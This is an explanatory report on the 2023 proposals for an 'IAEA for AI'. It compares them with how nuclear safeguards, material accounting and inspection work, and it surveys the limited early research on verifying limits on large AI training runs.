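# Calls for an IAEA for AI, and why international verification was not ready in 2023

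## What the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC do, and how nuclear inspection works

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and some researchers proposed an international body for artificial intelligence. They compared it to existing organisations, mainly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These three do very different work, and only the IAEA carries out verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. Its methods took some forty years to reach roughly their present form.

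The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. The panel does no research of its own. Every few years, volunteer scientists read the published literature and write a long report on what researchers know and how sure they are of it. Governments then approve the summary line by line. One of the panel's task forces writes the methods countries use to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, but the panel does not check the estimates.

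CERN is a shared laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to build particle accelerators few of them could have afforded alone. Physicists from all over the world now run experiments at its site near Geneva. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. CERN does not inspect anyone, so even if a "CERN for AI" existed, some other body would have to police an agreement to limit AI.

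Under its Statute, in force since July 1957, the IAEA in Vienna must promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The second duty grew into safeguards, the system of declarations, accounting and inspection meant to detect nuclear material diverted to weapons. Member governments supervise the agency through a 35-country Board of Governors.

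### How safeguards work

The duty to accept inspection comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty. They volunteer a list of civilian facilities, and the agency picks some to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards on specified items only. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but it sees least in the states that have nuclear weapons. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because the United States and China lead in the technology.

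The IAEA's template for agreements under the treaty is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Planning an inspection requires numerical definitions of both "significant" and "timely".

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so they are not critical masses. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming that it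 has everything else ready. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors. Inspectors therefore have to visit plutonium stores far more often than stocks of fresh reactor fuel.

These numbers have limited legal force. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, traces them to 1977, seven years after the treaty took effect, when an advisory group sent the agency estimates for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. The advisers called the estimates provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

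Inspection starts with a declaration in which the state says what it holds and does. The state must send its first report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility, and the agency uses this description to draw up "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. The state then reports changes in stock every month, and at intervals the operator stops to measure everything in the area.

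Inspectors then compare the plant's records with the state's reports and with supporting documents, such as shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results, and work out how much material should be on site. The agency also matches each shipment in one area's reports against the receipt in another's, so a false entry would escape this check only if the other area's report contained a matching false entry.

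Next they measure. Nobody can assay every container in a large store, so inspectors draw a random sample, and its size depends on the loss they want to catch. The IAEA uses this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, n is the number to check, β is the risk the agency accepts of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty to collect the amount in question. If a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. Inspectors must check 32 containers to have a 50% chance of picking at least one of those four, and 88 to have a 90% chance.

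That calculation assumes that an inspector who picks an emptied container will notice. A portable radiation detector is usually enough to detect a completely empty one. If a thief takes a little from every container, any container the inspector picks will be short, but the loss is harder to measure. Inspectors therefore take small samples of the material for chemical analysis, much of it at the agency's own laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria.

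Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or door since the last inspection, and a camera records what has moved. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors need not measure the same material again. Staff may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft, and inspectors have to remeasure the material to check whether any is missing.

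### The material balance

All this accounting comes together in one sum, which the agency calculates for each material balance area over each period between stocktakings:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. According to its records, it should hold 505 kg at the end of the year, but the stocktaking finds 503 kg.

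500 + 40 − 35 − 503 = 2 kg

Two kilograms of plutonium is a quarter of a significant quantity, but a shortfall of that size does not show that anyone has taken it. If the plutonium sat in countable, sealed fuel assemblies, the sum should come to exactly zero, and any other result would call for an investigation. The accounts of a plant that handles powders and liquids never balance exactly, because material clings to pipes and filters and every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. In some years the sum is negative, and the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

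So the agency compares the result with the expected error, expressed as a standard deviation. The IAEA's benchmarks for this error, set in the 1970s from operating experience, are 0.5% for plants that make plutonium fuel and 1% for plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. For a stock of about 500 kg, 0.5% is 2.5 kg. The missing 2 kg is less than one standard deviation, so an inspector would have no statistical reason to suspect a theft. The usual test raises an alarm only beyond two or three standard deviations, here 5 kg or 7.5 kg. If the plant could measure five times more accurately, one standard deviation would be 0.5 kg, and the missing 2 kg would be four standard deviations, enough to raise an alarm at either threshold.

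The same arithmetic gives the chance of catching a real diversion of 8 kg from this plant, if the errors follow a normal distribution, as the agency traditionally assumes.

| Standard deviation | Alarm set at | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg (0.5%) | 5 kg (two standard deviations) | about 88% |
| 2.5 kg (0.5%) | 7.5 kg (three standard deviations) | about 58% |
| 5 kg (1%) | 15 kg (three standard deviations) | about 8% |

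A lower alarm threshold catches more thefts but also raises more false alarms. If measurements are poor, the calculation is nearly useless for a plant of this size, even when the bookkeeping is honest. This is presumably why INFCIRC/153 has the agency state the limits of accuracy alongside the amount unaccounted for, and why it treats seals and cameras as an important complement to the accounts. A thief might also take only a few hundred grams at a time, so the agency adds up the results of successive periods and looks for a drift.

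### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

When figures or observations do not agree, inspectors first look for an innocent explanation. If they find none, the agency may classify the discrepancy as an anomaly. Anomalies include missing material, a state's refusal to let inspectors into a place where they have a right to go, and tampering with a camera.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board may also make such a report when the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The agency therefore does not have to prove that a bomb programme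 exists, and a state that shuts inspectors out can still be reported.

Iran is the current case. On 12 June 2025 the Board found the country in non-compliance, and a year later it called on Tehran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026), and it came after the agency had lost access to key sites following the Israeli and American attacks. Russia and China voted against the referral, and each can veto Security Council action.

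### How the system grew

The Statute of 1957 gave the agency the authority to inspect but almost none of the procedures described above. The Board approved the first set of rules in 1961, which covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors made their first field visit the following year. New rules in 1965 covered reactors of every size, and the Board extended them to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

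These early rules applied to particular items, such as a reactor that a state had bought under a promise of peaceful use or material that it had chosen to submit. Governments carefully limited the inspectors. Under the text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors could not operate a facility or give orders to its staff, and they had to keep the number of inspections to a minimum and protect commercial secrets. Inspectors of chemical plants would later have to protect commercial secrets too.

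After the NPT entered into force in 1970, the agency needed broader agreements that covered all the nuclear material in a country. The Board approved INFCIRC/153 as their basis in April 1971, and states concluded the first of these comprehensive agreements in 1972. The agreements applied even to material that a state had failed to declare, but in practice inspectors spent their time at declared sites, and on routine visits they had a right of access only to points agreed in advance.

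Inspection teams exposed this weakness after the Gulf War of 1991, when they uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had missed it almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. More accurate scales would not have helped, because the material balance tests whether a state's declaration is correct. It cannot be applied to an undeclared facility, which is a site that falls under the agreement but that the state has not reported.

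The agency began to revise its methods in 1993, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. A state that accepts it must report on much more than nuclear material, including its fuel-cycle research, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, generally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloth, which laboratories search for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The state can ask for "managed access", which allows it, for instance, to shield sensitive equipment from view, provided inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there. In 1999, 42 years after the Statute entered into force, the agency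 concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use.

### How a frontier AI model is made

An inspectorate for AI would count different things from a nuclear one. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To make one, a developer links many thousands of AI chips in a data centre by a fast network so that they work as one machine. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example, and analysts often count other chips in H100-equivalents. During a training run, which can last for months, the chips process a vast body of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which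 a rule applies. The finished weights are a computer file, and the same chips can then do other work, such as running the model to answer the public.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and operations can be counted. How far the comparison with plutonium holds is disputed, and it is clearly weakest for model weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and because the original stays in place, an inventory would not show a loss.

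## The 2023 calls: who asked for which body, and what it would do

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within five months commentators were asking for a world body to govern such systems. In April 2023 The Economist published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an essay by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Marcus and Reuel (2023) proposed a neutral, non-profit agency backed by governments, large technology companies and universities.

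This agency would mostly give advice and build tools. Its experts would work out policy for unplanned uses of chatbots, such as an employer feeding a job candidate's whole file to ChatGPT and asking for a verdict. They would write software to measure how much misinformation is circulating and how much of it AI produces. They would also be available to respond to new developments, such as programs that pursue goals by themselves, which amateurs began making that spring by chaining models together. Marcus and Reuel thought companies had a reason to support the agency, since 37 regulations mentioning AI had passed around the world in a year and no company would want to build a different model for each jurisdiction.

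They cited as precedents the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. They described ICAO as a softer model in which countries write their own laws and take advice. Because they did not choose between the two, it is unclear whether the AI agency would have inspected anybody. They also named no limit that a company or a state could break.

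The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, soon replied to the essay with *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. It feared that a government with such powers could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. This fear had some basis, since Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency to consider penalties for spreading misinformation. It applies less to a body that only limits the training of very large models.

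About a week before the Economist essay, the Financial Times published a much more drastic proposal, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. "God-like AI" was Hogarth's name for superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In a thought experiment called "The Island", researchers could legally try to build it only inside one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and products could leave only once the researchers had proved them safe. Hogarth pointed to CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research, and wanted governments to turn the leading companies into a similar organisation.

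But CERN is a poor precedent for the prohibition. It inspects nobody and has never had a monopoly. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a rival collider for decades. Hogarth did identify hardware as a physical point of control. The companies were waiting for new chips, which would let them train models in 2024 with up to 100 times the computing power used for the largest existing ones, so governments had until the end of 2023 to regulate access to the hardware. The essay did not explain how they would do so.

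A comparison with CERN could equally support developing AI faster. In *'Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI'*, Smith (2023) interviewed the founder of the group that assembled the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The founder wanted governments to pay for a public supercomputer so that citizens and researchers could keep pace with AI companies. Such a laboratory would not need inspectors because it would have no rules to enforce.

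### Altman and OpenAI in May

On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and suggested that the government license and test models above a capability threshold. According to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*, the licensing agency could be American or global, and it would have the power to revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, at the same hearing, disagreed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology. Such rules would be harder to verify internationally, because an inspectorate can count chips but can hardly follow every use of a model in every country.

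Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows Senator Dick Durbin raising the problem that a US agency would have no control over developers abroad, and asking how anyone could give a global body the authority to regulate them. Marcus, the third witness, had just suggested something like CERN for AI safety. He replied that the question was "probably over my pay grade".

Altman then cited the IAEA as proof that countries had done this before. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but thought it workable because few competitive AI chips existed, their supply chain was narrow and the United States had power over the companies in it. He reasoned that Washington could therefore set standards that other countries would have to follow. Nobody else at the hearing said anything as concrete about enforcement. The leverage he described, a threat to withhold chips, may persuade a country to join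 an agreement, but it does not show what the country does with the chips it already has.

Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the text that most later discussion goes back to. It is a short blog post with one paragraph about an agency. They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI beyond that level. Altman repeated this call in 2026.

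The agency would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute", but OpenAI gave no figure for either. An inspector can estimate a developer's compute from the number of chips and how long they run, even before training ends, but measuring capability requires testing the model. Developers who find more efficient methods can also reach the same capability with less compute, so the compute threshold that matches a given capability will change.

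Above the threshold, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a model, and set how securely the developer had to keep it. This goes well beyond the IAEA, which inspects reactors but does not license them or decide how a state may use their electricity. The power to limit deployment is closer to that of a medicines regulator, which can keep a product off the market. But the paragraph lacks some of the most basic elements of nuclear safeguards. It does not mention a declaration for inspectors to check, undeclared facilities, or what happens when a government refuses entry.

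The founders gave one sentence to how compliance would be checked, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave them some hope that the idea was practicable. They had reason for hope, since a training run on that scale is hard to hide. But electricity use shows only that a data centre is busy, and it could look much the same whether the chips were training a new model or answering the public's questions.

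OpenAI also proposed that companies first adopt parts of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into effect. Nuclear safeguards developed in the opposite order, with the Statute first and inspections some years later. Starting with practice lets companies and regulators find out which checks work before diplomats write them into a treaty. But during the voluntary stage each company vouches for itself, and its competitors, especially those in other countries, cannot check whether it is telling the truth.

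The post also suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year, which would be even harder to verify. There was no agreed unit of capability for setting such a limit. Compute was easier to measure. By Hogarth's figures, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, or a little over sixfold a year. A draft treaty of November 2023 used a cap on compute.

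Further down, the founders argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. That would require "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even this might fail. The argument also counts against their own proposal, because a state has to be able to detect a large secret training run whether it wants to be sure that nobody is exceeding an agreed rate of growth or that everyone has stopped completely. A limit with a high threshold is easier to police than a total ban, because small efforts do not matter, but it needs the same kind of surveillance.

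### The Secretary-General's endorsement

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed the idea on 12 June while talking to reporters after his opening remarks at a press conference in New York. The remarks themselves, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), were mainly about hatred and lies on social media and did not mention an agency. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reported that Guterres was "favorable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA but pointed out that only member states could create one. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea. China Daily (2023) quoted Guterres more fully, including his wish to start with an advisory body that would prepare possible initiatives. *Trending UN News* (2023), from PassBlue, a news site that covers the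 United Nations, noted that Guterres admired the IAEA as a body of knowledge and that he did not say how an AI agency would be financed.

Five weeks later, Guterres set out the idea more carefully at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as models. The entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, supply governments with expertise, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". The speech comes no closer to verification than that last phrase. Because the three models are so different, a government could support the proposal while expecting either a team of inspectors or a periodic report.

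Guterres was more open than most about the difficulties. He said that powerful models were already available to the public, that private companies had a leading role with few parallels in other strategic technologies, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". The last point is true of a model's weights but less true of the chips and buildings used to produce them, and most later work on verification focuses on that hardware.

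### A panel before an agency

By October the prominent proposals had become more modest. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, wanted to start with a scientific panel like the IPCC and then add a CERN-like body for AI safety research, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* also reported. An equivalent of the IAEA might eventually follow to audit AI systems. Each step would require more of governments than the one before, and verification would come last.

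Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed only a first step, an International Panel on AI Safety. Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), came out two weeks before a British summit on AI safety. The panel would regularly report which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. It would do no primary research and propose no policy. Suleyman and Schmidt thought these limits would keep it cheap and impartial.

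Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller outline on 27 October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. They wanted the panel to develop internationally recognised benchmarks and to protect companies' intellectual property so that all the major developers would share detailed information with it. The panel would avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority.

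Here the comparison with the IPCC is weaker than it looks. Climate scientists publish their measurements, so the panel can read them, but much of the important evidence about frontier AI is held by a few companies that don't have to share it. Suleyman and Schmidt recognized this and hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness. Where it could not get full access, it would compile what was public. Under this proposal, a company that withheld a dangerous result would risk only its reputation.

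A fact-finding body could still help prepare for an inspectorate. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, July 2023) had argued that the world could agree on an observatory straight away, and that more serious regulation would be impossible without one. The nuclear inspectors' estimates of significant quantities and conversion times also depended on technical knowledge that somebody had to gather first.

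Scientists from China and the West went further on 31 October, after a meeting near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China, Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Stuart Russell from the United States among the participants. Their joint statement, summarised in AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, asked for mandatory registration of advanced models, third-party audits, procedures to shut down an unsafe system immediately, and government monitoring of large data centres. Most of these duties fell to national governments. At the international level, the scientists asked only for a coordination process and did not name an agency. They had still agreed, across the main geopolitical divide, on measures that a government could check.

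### What researchers designed

In the academic paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, asked which tasks need an international body and sorted them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing power for safety research. Only the Governance Organization might need inspectors, and the authors treated monitoring as an option for a future agreement.

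The proposals for "an IAEA for AI" and "a CERN for AI" do not compete, because the two bodies would do different tasks. Separating these tasks also helped critics of a single large agency. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal that uses this classification, advised the UN against creating a broad agency without a specific mandate. It also expressed doubt that the UN should build a laboratory like CERN, and suggested that the UN's experience would be more useful in technical standards and ethics.

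The most developed plan for making countries comply came from Robert Trager and colleagues, Reuel among them, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023). Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country oversees AI developers, for example through licensing.
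2. The organisation examines whether each country's laws and regulators meet the standards, and certifies those that do.
3. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling them specialised chips.

Aviation already has something similar. ICAO audits how well states oversee airline safety, and the United States restricts carriers from countries that fall short of ICAO standards, so Marcus and Reuel understated ICAO's role when they described it as only an adviser. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

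This design is attractive because the international body has perhaps two hundred governments to examine and never has to enter a company's laboratory. Trade gives countries a reason to join. But an auditor of regulators mostly finds out whether a country has good rules and a competent office to apply them. If a government wants its leading company to beat its competitors, that office may ignore violations, and a certificate would then be worth little. The plan also leaves out military AI, where the temptation to cheat is probably greatest.

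In October Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the opposite arrangement, a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such work, share the benefits among themselves and leave narrower AI unrestricted. This is close to Hogarth's Island, but adds member states and a plan for sharing the benefits. The proposal explicitly leaves out the politics of a moratorium and the rules needed to enforce a ban on large training runs, so it does not explain how forbidden laboratories would be found.

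Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature that autumn and found seven models for an international AI institution, which were scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. Verification falls mainly under enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) looked back on the calls and expected several overlapping institutions to emerge instead of a single one.

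The last column of the table records whether the proposers named any way to find out if others were keeping the rules.

| Caller, 2023 | Model named | Function wanted | Means of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, April | CERN | One secure laboratory; a ban on all other work on "God-like AI" | Control of access to advanced chips, without details |
| Marcus and Reuel, April | IAEA or ICAO | Policy advice; tools for audits and for measuring misinformation | None; audit tools still to be developed |
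| Altman in the Senate, May | IAEA | Licences and safety standards | None; chip supply as leverage |
| OpenAI, May | IAEA | Inspections, audits, tests and restrictions above a threshold | Tracking of compute and energy, without a method |
| Guterres, June and July | IAEA, ICAO or IPCC | Expertise, monitoring and governance | None |
| Ho and colleagues, July | Several, including the IPCC, IAEA and CERN | Four institutions for separate tasks | Monitoring as a possible later function |
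| Trager and colleagues, August | ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force and the UN's maritime agency | Certification of countries, backed by trade restrictions | Review of national regulators; none for secret projects |
| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October | An exclusive consortium | Sole right to develop advanced AI | Deliberately left out |
| Hassabis, October | IPCC, then CERN, then IAEA | Assessment, safety research and eventually audits | None |
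| Suleyman and Schmidt, October | IPCC | Regular assessment of AI and its risks | None; no rules to check |
| Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford, October | None | Registration, audits and shutdown, mostly national | Third-party audits and monitoring of large data centres, without a method |

### Did the companies mean it?

Senator Durbin said at the May hearing that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Some people found the companies' pleas suspicious. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called the danger of God-like AI "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital, according to Hogarth's essay. It wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023), a polemic in the British opinion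 magazine Spiked, claimed that the real purpose of licences was to protect the existing technology giants' advantages. It also dismissed Suleyman and Schmidt's panel.

These critics made two accusations. The first was that licences would entrench the leaders, because a company with billions of dollars can pay for auditors and lawyers and a new competitor may not be able to. OpenAI's post contains a partial answer. Its founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. That exemption would spare a small start-up but not a rival about to catch up with OpenAI, which is the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear.

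The other accusation is that companies could delay rules for what they were already selling by talking about a future superintelligence and an agency that would take years to create. The texts give this some support. OpenAI's founders thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies and that society's likely approaches to them were appropriate. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against "over-regulating" before politicians understood the subject, and proposed a panel with no power to regulate. Yet Altman also asked the Senate to require licences and supported independent audits. Hogarth, an investor who owned shares in Anthropic, made one of the strictest demands, that governments take the profit motive out of its work.

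The proposals committed the companies to very little. OpenAI's voluntary first step had no date and no outside examiner, and no company could be in breach until someone chose a threshold and a way to measure it.

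## How little AI verification work existed in 2023, and why

In June 2023, a diplomat who wanted to act on Guterres's suggestion could have read the main work on checking an AI agreement in a few days. Researchers had published a list of promising directions, a method for inspecting armed drones, a design for checking large training runs, and a study of nuclear inspection written with AI in mind. The last two had come out only that spring. None of them reported a trial in a working data centre, the cost figures were rough, and no organisation had inspectors to send.

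A member of the public who read OpenAI's post also noticed the gap, and asked online how anyone could limit home-made training runs without limiting the other things people do with the same computers. The post contains no answer to this question.

### What a diplomat could have read

The oldest of the four works is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), which has 59 authors. AI companies had been publishing ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether a company was following them. The authors therefore looked for ways to support "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false.

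"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations, one of which was that an AI laboratory should measure, in great detail, the computing power used in a single project. Developers had no standard way of reporting this, so outsiders could not compare one company's figure with another's, even if both companies were honest. Three years later, OpenAI proposed an agency whose authority might cover only projects above a certain level of computing power.

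In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues described an idea that much later work relies on. Governments can count, track and inspect chips because they are physical objects that have to be manufactured, and each can perform only a finite, known number of operations per second. Code, data and models are harder to monitor because anyone can copy them easily. The researchers called their discussion exploratory and said it was unclear what hardware checks would look like or how feasible they would be.

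The next work concerned weapons. In *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) wrote that "few practical verification mechanisms have been proposed" and suggested some. The main example is a military drone that must not fire without a human decision. States would never let foreign inspectors read all of a drone's software, so the inspectors would examine only the parts that release the weapon and trace where the command to fire can come from. If the command can come from software they aren't allowed to see, they have to assume that an AI could give it.

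The owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors had left. Mittelsteadt suggested that the inspectors keep a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the code, which would change if anyone altered the code. Another suggestion was a sensor that would detect changes in the drone's electromagnetic emissions. Researchers with American military funding had used a nearly identical technique to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time, but the sensor for AI inspections was still theoretical. Mittelsteadt described the report as "a list of possibilities, not answers".

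Little of this carries over to frontier AI. An AI chip wired to a drone's weapon is suspicious in itself, but a data centre is full of AI chips, so an inspector has to find out what they are computing.

Other work available by then also dealt with the military. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, studied the historical record to ask why states sometimes manage to restrain weapons when they usually do not (CNAS, 2022). In May 2023, the same two researchers argued in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a total ban on military AI was unworkable, but that states could prohibit some uses if they could define them clearly and check on one another (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023).

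The work closest to what OpenAI had in mind was *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023), whose title refers to a language model. It proposed detecting forbidden training runs by combining records kept on the chips, records kept by the developer and a register of who owns each chip. The design was meant to work even against a government's own hackers, but Shavit described it as high-level rather than "shovel-ready". Its main contribution was to break a seemingly hopeless problem into narrower technical ones, some of them unsolved. If those proved unsolvable, the system would need a different design or more modest goals.

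Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the security features the design needed, and governments might not be able to find them. Shavit suggested that willing companies practise physical inspections with non-profits and government bodies, partly to get better estimates of the cost.

### A first estimate of the cost

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) appeared in April. Others had compared AI with nuclear weapons, but Baker found no earlier study that looked closely at verification. The paper was cautiously hopeful about verifying rules on very large training runs. It concluded that most of the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors had already overcome, provided that engineers first developed secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets,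 and governments first set up a limited inspection system that they could later strengthen. Neither preparation was far advanced in 2023.

Baker also estimated that the number of inspections would be manageable. The world had somewhere between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, only some of which held advanced AI chips, while the IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year.

To estimate the work on site, Baker assumed that a serious violation would tie up between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and deliberately overstated the number of chips in the world at 2.5 billion. The sampling formula that the IAEA uses for containers of plutonium gives the number of chips that inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the offenders:

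2.5 billion × (1 − 0.1^(1/100,000)) ≈ 58,000

2.5 billion × (1 − 0.1^(1/10,000)) ≈ 580,000

By Baker's figures, the IAEA examines roughly 165,000 items and seals a year, so even the larger number is only about three and a half times that. If the world had five million such chips, the larger number would fall to about 1,150.

These calculations are encouraging, but they assume that inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from and can recognize an offending chip when they pick one. Neither condition held in 2023. The estimate also excludes the cost of designing and making chips that keep the necessary records.

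Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. OpenAI's paragraph on an international agency, published a month later, includes none of the detail from this research.

| Work | What it offered | Prototype or test | Cost | Who would inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Ways for developers to back up their claims; the idea of counting chips | None for arms control | Not estimated | Outside auditors, on a model still to be researched |
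| Mittelsteadt, 2021 | Ways to show that AI does not control a weapon | A similar sensor had detected malware | Not estimated | Unnamed third parties |
| Shavit, March 2023 | A design for detecting forbidden training runs | None; several open problems | To be refined through trial inspections | Governments or an international consortium |
| Baker, April 2023 | Lessons from nuclear treaties; an outline of chip inspections | None | Rough, for inspections only | An unspecified international organisation |

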